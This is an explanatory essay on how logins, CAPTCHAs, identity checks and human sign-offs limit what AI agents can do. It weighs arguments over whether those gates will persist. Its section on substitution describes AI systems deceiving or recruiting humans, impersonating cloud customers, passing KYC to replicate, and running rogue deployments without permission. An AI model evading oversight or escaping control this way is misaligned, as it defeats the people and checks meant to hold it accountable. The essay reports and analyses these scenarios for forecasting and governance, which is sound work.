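# Logins, identity checks and human sign-offs as limits on what AI agents can do through software

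## How logins, identity checks and sign-offs stop a program

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, accounts and websites. To book a flight or publish an app, it has to go through systems that belong to other people. Those systems have gates, which are points where the visitor can't continue without typing a password, passing a test, showing a passport or getting someone's signature. Gates are older than AI agents, and most exist to keep out thieves, spammers and other unauthorized users. They now also limit how much an agent can do by itself, and people disagree about which gates require a human and how long they will continue to.

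### What an agent is and how it acts

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of thirty widely used products, does not propose one. It includes products that work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside the conversation and cope with vague or unfamiliar tasks. In practice, a product must be able to use a tool at least three times without step-by-step instructions, and to write to a computer as well as read from it, which excludes chatbots that only answer questions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes agents as systems that can decide and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals".

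The model inside an agent only produces output such as text. A surrounding program gives it the goal and a list of tools, and the model replies with a request, such as opening a page or running a command. The program carries out the request and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished or something blocks it.

An agent's requests reach outside services by two main routes, which *Agentic Web* (2025) treats as separate designs. One is the application programming interface (API), a set of structured requests that a service accepts from other programs. An API request usually carries a credential to show who the caller is, such as a password, a key, a certificate, or a token (a string of characters that the service issued earlier). The other route is the ordinary website, where the agent reads the page, clicks and types as a customer would, often in a browser where a person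 has already logged in. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, warns that agents that use websites this way bypass the controls that services built into their APIs.

A software-only action is anything an agent can do through a computer without a person doing a step for it. Writing code is one. Opening an account may not be, however well the agent can program, because an account is a record on someone else's server and its owner sets the terms for creating it. Without a password, an agent has no more access than any other stranger unless it breaks in.

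Contracts are a further obstacle because software, unlike a company, is not a legal person, an entity that the law lets own property, make contracts and be sued. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which argues for building a separate blockchain infrastructure for agents, concedes that agents cannot enter binding agreements without a legal entity to sponsor them. An agent can draft a supply contract, but the contract generally binds a company only if the people who run the company have given a person or a program the authority to agree to it.

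### Who is asking, and what they may do

Suppose a woman goes to a bank to withdraw money from her mother's account. The teller looks at her passport and is satisfied that she is who she says she is. This is authentication, which means establishing who or what is making a request. The teller must also check whether she may withdraw the money. This is authorization, which means deciding what an authenticated party may do. It depends not on her passport but on a form her mother signed, which allows her to withdraw up to $200 a week until further notice.

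The mother in this story is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf someone else acts. Her form is the paper equivalent of delegated authorization, a limited and revocable permission for software to act in a principal's name. If the bank also calls her before any large withdrawal, she is an approver too, a person whose consent the gate requires before the action takes effect.

If an agent takes the daughter's place, the bank has more to check. South describes authenticating both the agent and the user behind it, then deciding whether the agent may take a particular action for that user at that moment. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) sets a similar standard, under which a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user granted the permissions in question.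 *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that the limits must continue to apply as the work proceeds, which matters when one agent passes part of a job to another.

Many agents skip all of this and act with the user's own credentials, as if the daughter had borrowed her mother's card and PIN and the cash machine had recorded a withdrawal by the mother. South calls this impersonation and wants delegation to replace it, because a service that cannot tell the agent from the user cannot give the agent narrower permissions or determine afterwards which of them did what. Delegation has its own problem. The usual security rule is "least privilege", which means granting only the permissions a task needs, and Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can apply it to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

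### Three kinds of barrier

Gates stop programs for different reasons, and the reason determines what would remove the barrier.

A capability-gap barrier stops a program by setting a task it cannot perform. The standard example is the CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs. Better models remove this kind of barrier without any change in the law and without anyone giving the program a password or other credential.

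A secret-based barrier stops anyone who lacks a particular item, such as a password, key, phone or identity document. Intelligence is little help, because anyone without the phone that receives a six-digit code must guess among a million possibilities in a handful of tries. Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* describes a check that works only on a phone or tablet, so a program on a server fails it. A person who has the required item can often pass it to an agent in a few seconds, which removes the barrier.

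An accountability-based barrier exists so that there is someone to sue, fine, strike off a professional register or jail if things go wrong. For example, when the US telephone regulator, the FCC (2026), proposed that phone companies check their customers more strictly, it complained that lax checks made it hard to hold the criminals behind illegal calls accountable. Making a model more capable does not remove this kind of barrier. An agent can get past it only if the rule changes or an accountable person or organisation takes responsibility.

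One way to classify an unclear case is to imagine an agent that performs every task perfectly and holds every password and document. If the institution would still object once it learned that no person or company was responsible for the agent, the gate is at least partly about accountability.

### Launching a small paid service

In 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a small web app that turns a photograph of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. AI wrote all of the code, but Karpathy writes in *Vibe coding MenuGen* that most of the work took place in the browser, where he had to open accounts with several services, copy keys between them, buy a domain name, wait for an approval and set up payments. Some of these steps were merely inconvenient because the settings pages were designed for a person with a mouse, and agents that can operate a browser have since made them less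 of an obstacle. The other steps, such as the approval, were deliberate barriers.

An agent told to launch a similar business would need hosting from a supplier, typically one like AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm. It would also need an email address, and Google's *Verify your account* and Proton's *Human verification* explain what may prevent it from getting one. Twilio's *Phone Number Regulatory FAQ* covers the phone numbers Twilio supplies to businesses, and Stripe's *Identity verification for connected accounts* covers the account that receives customers' money. *Registrant Agreement and Email Verification*, from the Canadian domain seller Webnames.ca, covers the web address. The law sets the requirements for the company and the professional licence.

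| Step | Gate | Kind of barrier | Who set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | AWS requires an email address and password, a payment method, a code sent to a phone, acceptance of its customer agreement and sometimes a CAPTCHA | All three | The hosting company |
| Email address | Google sometimes requires a code sent to a phone; Proton may require a CAPTCHA or a code | Secret-based at Google; capability-gap or secret-based at Proton | The email provider |
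| Phone number | In many countries Twilio must collect the user's name and address, with proof of address, an identity document or both | Secret-based and accountability-based | National regulators and phone carriers |
| Payment account | Stripe collects and verifies details of the business, the person opening the account and often the owners, sometimes with a scan of a government ID | Secret-based and accountability-based | Financial regulators, country by country |
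| Domain | Webnames.ca must verify the holder's email address or phone number within 15 days or disrupt the domain | Mainly secret-based | ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, through its contract with sellers |
| Company | Registration, with human directors or beneficiaries behind the company | Accountability-based | Legislatures |
| Medical or legal advice, if the service gives any | A licensed doctor or lawyer who takes responsibility for it | Accountability-based, though the exams for the licence also test ability | Legislatures and licensing bodies |

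The last column matters as much as the third, because whoever set a gate can usually remove it. Google checks phones to stop spammers and "confirm you're a real person", and could drop the check if it found a better way to stop spam. Stripe can't drop its checks so freely, because its *"Know Your Customer" obligations* attributes them to its regulators. "Know your customer", or KYC, is the duty of banks and some other firms to establish who their customers are, so a payment company that waived it for agents would be breaking the rules. Stripe's *Upcoming requirements updates* gives the duty's purpose as preventing crimes such as money laundering, fraud and tax evasion.

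Several of the rows combine different kinds of requirement, so predictions about agents can easily be wrong. At AWS, the CAPTCHA tests ability, the phone code tests possession, and the customer agreement establishes who owes the bill. A model that solves the CAPTCHA has met only one of these requirements. AWS also uses the phone number to confirm who owns the account.

A bank's photo check tests whether an applicant has an identity card and ties the account to a named person in a single step. The applicant photographs the card and, in many versions, their own face. The bank, the tax office and the courts can find that person later, which matters more to the bank's regulator than possession of the card. If a forged picture got through, the account would still have no answerable person behind it, and the bank would have every reason to close it once it found out.

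### Agents with and without someone behind them

So far the agent in the example has had no particular owner. Whether it has one changes nearly every row of the table.

An agent may have a cooperating principal, a person or organisation that wants the task done and will supply its name, money and documents. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and sells domains, announced on April 30 that such agents could open Cloudflare accounts, buy domains and put an app online. The user logs in to Stripe and tells the agent what to build, and the agent picks the services it needs from a catalogue. Stripe vouches for the user's identity, Cloudflare creates the account and issues a token, and Stripe supplies a separate payment token so that the agent never handles the card number. The agent can spend up to $100 a month with each provider unless the user raises the limit.

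Cloudflare's description of this procedure includes no CAPTCHA or phone code, but it does include a user who has signed in, has a way to pay and has accepted the terms of service. Many of the remaining checks concern accountability, and the user completes those checks mostly before the agent starts work.

An agent with no human sponsor is a different actor from one that has a sponsor, even if both run on the same model. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) places the two at opposite ends of a scale. At one end, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and means of payment, and can halt the agent by revoking its credentials. At the other, which the paper presents as a near-term possibility, the agent has no fixed sponsor and pays its own costs, but has serious trouble getting ordinary banking because it lacks a natural person's identity.

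An agent might end up without a principal's help in less deliberate ways. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers agents whose principals die. The principal normally holds the owner's keys, sets the objective and collects the profit, and after the death the software may keep running with nobody in that role. An agent may also have a principal but be doing something that person never agreed to. At any login, identity check or sign-off where it would need the principal's help, it is in much the same position as an agent with no principal.

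Much of the disagreement about agents and gates comes from confusing these two actors. People who say that agents can already open accounts and spend money are probably thinking of the Cloudflare sort, and they are right about it. Those who reply that no agent can get through a bank's identity check may be thinking of software with nobody behind it. Both statements can be true, and evidence for one does little to settle the other. Official standards work has so far concentrated on the easier case. Booth and colleagues limit their planned project to agents inside organisations and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later.

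A willing principal can clear most of the checks in the table in an afternoon by reading out a code, uploading a passport and signing as the company's director. The final row is the exception, because few principals are doctors or lawyers, and the others have to find a professional willing to risk a licence. For an agent on its own, the CAPTCHA is no harder than before, but the difficulty starts at the phone number, the first row in which a regulator may want to know who is using the service and where they live.

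## The case that human steps will last

The case that human steps will last does not depend on models staying weak. Even if AI agents soon draft contracts better than most lawyers, a bank might still ask who is responsible for the account. The case rests on four independent arguments: institutions change slowly, accountability needs someone with something to lose, operators tighten their checks when abuse rises, and engineers can build new checks where models have learned to pass the old ones.

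### Institutions change slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the first argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and diffusion, which is the spread of a technology through society. Diffusion can require new laws and differently organised firms, so faster invention does not necessarily speed it up. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station opened. The gains came once factory owners had rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

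Caution about safety slows adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about fifty uses of machine learning to inform decisions about individuals, such as by predicting crime or child maltreatment, and most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help warn a doctor who has not yet noticed the condition.

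The essay is about the economy in general, though it does count financial controls and safety regulations among the layers of protection around consequential decisions. Applied to gates, the argument goes like this:

1. AI changes the world when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. In consequential settings, organisations, laws and safety practices limit how fast people deploy it.
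3. Those limits lie outside the models, so better models do not remove them.
4. Therefore gates in consequential settings will remain long after agents are able to do the work behind them.

The case depends mainly on the claim that the limits lie outside the models. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this claim even to AI that improves its own design, arguing in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many of the limits on its power "are (and should be) external".

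Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known opponents are the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, these forecasters deny that advanced AI will be slow to spread once it exists. People who think adoption is already fast cite figures such as an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors reported using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the survey counted mundane uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before, and malpractice liability and professional codes still restrain doctors. Those numbers predate today's agents, so they are weaker evidence now than when the guide came out. But in November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The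 missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still held that human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, would set the pace.

A more damaging objection is that slow adoption restrains only those who adopt AI through institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker can cause harm without going through "the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and on how well society prepares. The slowness of hospitals and banks is therefore a good reason to expect them to keep requiring human sign-offs, but a poor reason to expect those sign-offs to stop an agent with no sponsor.

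Narayanan and Kapoor also don't defend every gate. They expect that if a human must approve each action, either the human will start approving everything without checking, or a less safe competitor without the rule will win. They put more faith in audits, in monitoring that calls a person when something looks wrong, and in designs that make actions reversible. Kapoor and colleagues go further and criticise people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed, citing bans on AI legal advice as one example. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe the rules against practising law without a licence as a bottleneck that may keep consumers from using AI at all. They expect this barrier to hold unless the rules are reformed, and they favour reform.

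### A signature needs a signer who can lose something

The second argument would apply even if institutions moved quickly. An engineer's certificate for a bridge is valuable partly because, if it is wrong, the engineer could lose their licence, a lot of money or, in a serious enough case, their freedom. The technology blogger Rod Trent writes in *Don't Blame the Bot* (2026) that an agent has no "court date", that nobody can fire it, and that it "cannot absorb the cost of the mistake".

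The legal scholars Jason Allen and Florian Gamper make a more careful version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). They argue that liability must ultimately fall on human beings or existing legal persons such as companies. They think calling AI systems "mere tools" is too simple, but they also reject proposals to make these systems legal persons.

Set out in steps:

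1. Some gates exist so that a person who suffers harm has someone to hold responsible.
2. Holding someone responsible works only if that party can lose money, a licence or liberty.
3. Software has none of these, and the law should not invent a legal personality for it.
4. Therefore a person or company must stand behind any step that exists for accountability, however well software performs it.

The case depends mostly on the premise that the institution wants someone to lose something, and would not settle for a correct result or an insurance payout. A bank's regulator plausibly wants that, but many customers don't. LLRX's *The accountability premium* suggests that lawyers probably value professional accountability more than their clients can or will pay for, since for most people the alternative to an expensive lawyer is a downloaded form, a friend's advice or nothing at all. A defender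 can answer that courts, opponents and later buyers also rely on the signature, and that a client can't waive a requirement that a legislature wrote to protect other people. That answer is fair for a court filing but less so for a letter to a landlord.

Another objection is that even if someone must be answerable, it may not be the right person. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish asked who absorbs the impact when an automated system fails. The phrase "moral crumple zone" compares that person to the part of a car that buckles in a crash. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) applies the idea to companies that name a human owner for each agent. The owner may be an employee who did not design the system, can't fully inspect it and had little power to stop it. In September 2026 *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether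 governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail, and 72% agreed. That supports keeping responsibility with humans, but it doesn't settle which humans should be responsible. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that the law on this still has essential gaps, especially over the companies that develop the models.

Those who hold the accountability view can reply that if the wrong person is being blamed, liability should be moved rather than abolished. SmarterArticles describes one such proposal, from a group at Harvard, to sort agents roughly as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever actually controls the agent.

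The argument also proves less than its supporters sometimes want, because accountability requires only that some person or company answer for what the agent does. Allen and Gamper's conclusion allows the answerable party to be a company, which can accept liability for a million transactions in advance without any employee looking at one of them. A rule that a human must review each case therefore needs another reason, such as a belief that the reviewer will catch errors.

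### Operators raise gates after abuse

The third argument is that operators will respond to agents as they did to earlier nuisances. It holds if abuse burdens operators or regulators, they can see where it comes from, and tightening checks would burden them less than the abuse does. In that case, more fraud by agents will lead to more checks, and a forecast based on better models but the checks of 2026 would underestimate the barriers of 2029.

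Narayanan and Kapoor supply a precedent for barriers rising after harm. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Automated high-frequency trading may have played a part, and new curbs on trading followed, including circuit breakers that halt it automatically. Defences against phishing, the fraudulent emails that trick people into giving up passwords, also developed over decades of attacks and now include mail filters, browser warnings and staff training. The US telephone regulator's proposal for stricter customer checks, prompted by illegal calls, fits the same pattern. But circuit breakers and mail filters work without a person, so these precedents are better evidence that harm leads to new barriers than that the new barriers will require a human.

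The premise most likely to fail is that the operator notices the abuse and suffers the consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor offer the counterexample of social media, where critics blame recommendation algorithms for many harms, yet companies underemphasised safety and regulators were slow to act. They think transport differs because everyone can see who caused a plane crash, while researchers still dispute what the algorithms did. A stolen payment or a fake account used for spam looks more like the crash, because there is a victim, an amount lost and a record of which service let it through. When an agent harms nobody in particular, the argument gives little reason to expect the operator to respond. Operators may still object to such agents for commercial reasons, as Amazon has to shopping agents, but that motive is less predictable.

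Competition could also lead companies to drop their checks, since those that do may win customers from those that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such races to the bottom are common and cite American steamboats, mines and meatpacking. In their account, the race ended once regulation made companies bear the costs of poor safety. The third argument therefore depends partly on the first, because legislatures have to pass the regulation, and they are among the institutions that change slowly.

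### Engineers can build new barriers

A CAPTCHA fails once programs can solve it, but a service could instead require proof that a program can't produce just by being more capable. One proposal is the personhood credential, a digital proof from a trusted issuer that the holder is a real person, without revealing which one. Another is a registered identity for each agent, traceable to whoever is responsible for it. The reasoning is that intelligence does not help a program forge a well-designed cryptographic credential, that an issuer can check a person once and let many services rely on the result, and that services will require such credentials as older tests stop working. If all of this is right, better models could lead to more identity checks on the web than there are now.

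The argument depends mainly on the prediction that services will demand credentials. The cryptography matters less, because a shop that required a credential few people hold would turn away most of its customers.

One objection is that people can lend their credentials. Proof that a person exists does not prove that the person is performing the step, and someone willing to sell a login would presumably sell that proof too. Supporters can answer that an issuer may limit each person to one credential and revoke it after abuse, which gives the holder something to lose and makes bulk fraud harder. This is a reasonable answer to spam, where an attacker needs thousands of identities, but it does very little against a single agent with one cooperative human. Registered agent identities are meant for that case, though they aim only to establish who is responsible.

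Letting a few issuers vouch for everyone on the web would also create a weakness similar to one Kapoor and Narayanan see in attempts to keep powerful models out of circulation, which they call brittle for relying on "a single chokepoint". Supporters would need several independent issuers to avoid this, but the system would then be only as reliable as the least careful one.

### What would prove the position wrong

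Narayanan and Kapoor predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm in high-consequence tasks. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written jointly with the *AI 2027* forecasters, they accept that their view will have failed if, within a decade, anyone develops and deploys AI that can do virtually everything people can, only faster and cheaper. Both groups also say they would not be that surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. This much-repeated statement is hard to score as a forecast because AI succeeding by then would not contradict it.

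They also name recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and so speeds up its own progress, as the development most likely to undermine their view. In the 2025 guide, they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if that happens, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, repeats that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity of this kind. This fits awkwardly with the claim that the limits lie outside the models, because if that claim is right, faster AI research should not matter much.

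A more useful measure is the "diffusion gap" described in *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. It is the time from the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when AI actually does half of them. Narayanan and Kapoor would be right if the gap lasted decades and wrong if it lasted two years.

These forecasts concern the whole economy. The four arguments also imply narrower forecasts about logins, identity checks and sign-offs, for which this section uses a deadline of the end of 2029.

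| Argument | What it predicts by the end of 2029 | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions change slowly | US and EU banks still refuse an account to an applicant with no identified person or company behind it | Regulators drop the requirement and large banks open such accounts |
| Someone must have something to lose | No major legal system lets an AI system bear liability alone, with no person or company behind it | One does, and businesses routinely sign contracts with such systems |
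| Operators raise gates after abuse | Services that suffer a wave of fraud by agents make it harder to sign up | They absorb the losses, or sign-up becomes easier for unidentified programs |
| Engineers can build new barriers | Several of the largest consumer services require proof of personhood or a registered agent identity for actions open to anonymous visitors in 2026 | The schemes stay optional, or people sell credentials so cheaply that services stop trusting them |

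Cloudflare and Stripe already let agents open accounts for consenting customers, which does not count against any of these predictions. It would be stronger evidence against them if an agent with nobody to name as its customer opened an account, and the provider knew this and kept the account open.

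## The case that human steps will give way

There are two independent arguments that human steps will stop limiting what agents can do. The adaptation argument is that services will remove many of these steps because agents bring them paying customers. The substitution argument is that an agent needs only one willing provider, one way to pay or one helpful person, so human steps would be useless as protection even if they stayed in place and most companies wanted to keep agents out.

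### Services adapt to win customers

Every check at a checkout turns away some honest customers along with the thieves. *AI Helps Merchants Stop Holiday Fraud Without Losing Good Customers* (2026), from the payments trade publication PYMNTS, suggests that the most profitable way to prevent fraud may be the one that preserves the most legitimate business. Agents could make strict checks cost shops even more sales. If a shopper's agent can't get past one shop's CAPTCHA, it can buy the same product elsewhere within seconds, and the first shop may never learn that it lost the sale.

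Companies that build tools for agents write as if human steps were already disappearing. Cloudflare wrote of its arrangement with Stripe that, once a user has accepted the terms, "no human steps are otherwise required from start to finish". Visa (2025) announced that 2025 would be "the final year consumers shop and checkout alone", and predicted that millions of people would complete purchases through agents by the 2026 holidays. At the time of the announcement, Visa and its partners had completed hundreds of such transactions.

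Both companies earn more if agents buy more, so these statements are partly advertising. Stripe has the same interest, so its founders' caution is more persuasive. In their annual letter, which Payments Dive quoted in February 2026, Patrick and John Collison wrote that agentic commerce had been "overhyped too early in some corners" and would arrive in "small chunks".

Shops have nevertheless changed quickly. In early 2025, *Beyond the Sum* (2025) called payment systems "inherently hostile to autonomous agent participation" because they required identity documents, flagged rapid purchases as suspicious and had anti-bot measures at every stage. By November 2026, Walmart had opened a gateway through which customers could use Meta's agent, Muse, to find Black Friday deals, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta's Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026). Finding a deal is not the same as paying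 for it, but this change still came faster than the argument about slow institutions would suggest.

Shoppers have been slower to let agents buy for them. About 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). Agents placed about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*). The fraud-prevention company Forter found 197 times as many agent orders on its network as in the 2025 peak season, though this mostly reflects how few there were before (*Agentic BFCM*, 2026).

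Agents placed roughly 26,000 US orders on Cyber Monday if we take total spending from Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), assume an average order of about $98, Forter's figure for direct purchases, and apply the Black Friday rate. Visa's prediction covered more countries and a longer period, but 26,000 orders a day in the largest week of the year would not obviously lead to millions of customers. Adobe also found that AI traffic to US retail sites had risen 91% in a year, but that figure is for visits rather than purchases by agents.

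The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that brands with AI shopper agents grew holiday sales 69% faster than traditional retailers. This figure has limited relevance because those agents appear to be the brands' own assistants. Retailers that can afford such an assistant may also be growing faster anyway.

People in the payments business disagree about what is holding agents back. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, thinks consumers shop with AI but don't yet let it control payments, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven't* (2026). If he is right, services face little pressure from customers to drop human steps. PYMNTS's *Why Building AI Agents Is No Longer the Hardest Part* (2026), based on an interview with a Mastercard executive, instead attributes the delay to commerce's limited ability to let agents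 buy, which would mean customers are waiting. The survey figures fit McInerney's explanation better.

Shared standards could also take years. Participants in Clifford Chance's roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape (2026) drew a parallel with open banking, a scheme for sharing customers' bank data between firms. Open banking stalled partly because standards fragmented and institutions were reluctant to share their systems.

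But even if Visa was merely early and most shops welcome agents by 2029, those agents will have somebody paying. Visa designed its Trusted Agent Protocol to help shops tell malicious bots from "legitimate AI agents acting on behalf of consumers". In Axios' *Visa preps for AI holiday shoppers, agentic commerce* (2025), a Visa executive describes the message to the shop as "this isn't a bot. This is a registered and certified agent". *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a set of "Know Your Agent" checks. The first is to establish who operates the agent and "what legal person ultimately stands behind it".

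None of this lets in an agent with no sponsor. It could even make access harder for one, because a shop that recognises registered agents can block all other software without losing the customers who use registered agents. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the most valuable position in business payments is shifting to whoever decides what the software may do. The card networks therefore have their own reasons to want such a system, since a company in that position profits from controlling access as long as its own customers can get through.

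Registration is still far from universal. In the week of Black Friday, only 20% of the agent orders on Forter's network went through a commerce protocol, a standard way for agents and shops to deal with each other. The rest presumably went through checkouts built for people, where somebody still had to supply the means of payment.

The adaptation argument is therefore convincing for agents that work for a customer. A person who now types in a card number for each purchase may soon give one approval that covers a hundred purchases. But the argument is not evidence that an agent without a customer can gain access.

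### One weak alternative is enough

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, gave an influential version of the substitution argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems about as capable as people are cooperating to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could succeed. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each.

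The copies would need servers that nobody would shut down. Karnofsky suggests they could make money by trading and recruit human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises. The allies would rent servers and buy property in return for valuable inventions and instructions for getting rich. Because humans would officially own everything, the authorities might struggle to detect the arrangement. He adds in a footnote that an AI could rent computers by impersonating a customer, since cloud companies rarely ask anyone to show up in person.

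It makes little difference to an agent which company supplies its computing power. If ninety-nine hosting companies require a passport and the hundredth doesn't, the agent can use the hundredth, and stricter checks at the others won't stop it. Identity checks can fail this way without an AI uprising or millions of copies of an agent.

Some suppliers already require very few human steps. In February 2026 the blockchain company Alchemy began selling computing credits and data to agents that pay from a cryptocurrency wallet. The wallet both identifies the agent and makes the payment, and Digital Bytes' *AI agents now have on-chain credit scores* quotes Alchemy's chief executive saying that agents get access "without a human ever touching it". *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes agents that spend their earnings on the computing and storage that keep them running. One example is Spore.fun,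 a project launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets and social-media accounts. Both survival and extinction have occurred in its agent populations under market pressure. However, people launched these agents, and Qu and colleagues say today's agents typically still depend on a human operator.

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, judged that no barrier of this kind would decisively stop future AI agents from spreading on their own, though it based this view on much weaker models. Later tests lend it some support. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simplified versions of the steps an AI would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing customer checks for financial services and buying computing power. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across eleven of these evaluations,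 and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The institute thought success outside the laboratory was unlikely at the time, partly because an AI would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing, but models have improved considerably since.

The argument is weaker for tasks that take several steps, because an agent can choose among providers at each step but can't skip a step. The overall barrier is as strong as the hardest step, even if the agent picks the easiest provider for each one. If ten hosting companies ask for no documents but every way of paying them requires a passport, the passport check still stops the agent.

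Substitution also works best if providers' checks are independent, so that a refusal by one company does little to predict a refusal by the next. Companies that follow the same banking rules, or buy identity checks from the same supplier, may all refuse the same applicant. Sharing a supplier can also help an agent, since a forgery that passes the supplier's check at one company may pass it at the others.

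*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes deliberately closing off the alternatives. Every participating business would demand an authority credential from any agent it dealt with, so each new participant would leave unregistered agents with fewer resources. The plan works less well the more agents people deploy without registering them, so the paper calls for registration from the outset. Requiring a credential also doesn't stop an agent that breaks in. The paper cites an Anthropic test in which an open-weight model reached all eight machines on a small network in four out of five attempts, although the testers had made the intrusion trivial.

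It is also easier for an agent to gain access than to keep it if anyone is monitoring what it does. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, discusses registering wallets that agents control, capping their spending, flagging unusual transactions and preparing powers to cut agents off. These are proposals rather than rules, but several would still work after an agent had got through sign-up.

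METR's more recent *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It similarly concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected the robustness that agents could plausibly achieve to increase substantially within months. These agents were already inside the companies, so the finding is weak evidence about whether an outsider could pass an identity check.

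Monitoring is weaker against an agent that harms nobody, because operators have little reason to investigate it. Karnofsky similarly writes that a hidden AI operation might look like some people renting servers for a trading business.

Substitution is therefore a serious argument about large numbers of capable agents, or about one agent with a loyal human helper, but it is much weaker for a single agent that has to pass several checks alone and then go unnoticed for months. When a helper is involved, a person still performs the human step, so the bank or hosting company has a real name on file. That may help the police afterwards, but it doesn't stop the agent.

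### What this side predicts

The two arguments imply different forecasts, here with the same deadline of the end of 2029 as those for the other side.

- **Adaptation:** Most large US retailers and hosting companies let an agent open an account and pay after a single approval from its user, and agents place at least one online order in a hundred, about sixty times the Black Friday rate. The argument fails if agents remain a curiosity at the checkout, or if big services go back to requiring a person for each purchase.
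- **Substitution:** Researchers document an agent with no sponsor that has run for a year on computing it pays for, and that kept going after at least one provider cut it off. The argument looks wrong if every known case turns out to rely on accounts that a person keeps open, or if providers shut such agents down within weeks. An agent that hid successfully would not be in the records, so a lack of cases is weaker evidence than a confirmed one.

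The adaptation forecast is compatible with most of what the other side predicts. Agents could place a tenth of all orders in 2029 even if every bank still refused any agent that applied without a person or company behind it. The substitution forecast is harder to reconcile with the belief that human steps will keep such agents in check. The two sides disagree on six questions.

| Disputed question | If human steps last | If human steps give way |
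|---|---|---|
| Do tests still separate people from programs? | Services replace puzzles with proof that better models can't produce | Models pass the puzzles, and stricter tests drive away too many customers |
| Do secrets and identity checks hold? | Intelligence doesn't supply a phone or a genuine passport | Someone lends one, or one provider accepts a forgery |
| Are services opening to agents or closing? | They admit registered agents and block the rest | Competition pushes them to admit almost any agent that can pay |
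| Will law and the professions keep demanding a person? | Courts and regulators want someone who can lose money or a licence | Legislatures relax the rules, or one signature comes to cover thousands of actions |
| Can money move without identity? | Agents eventually need a bank or exchange that checks its customers | Agents earn and spend cryptocurrency without ever needing a bank |
| Are human helpers and approvers a safeguard or a weakness? | People notice something wrong and refuse | People accept payment, believe a false story or approve without looking |

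## Can programs pass tests meant for people?

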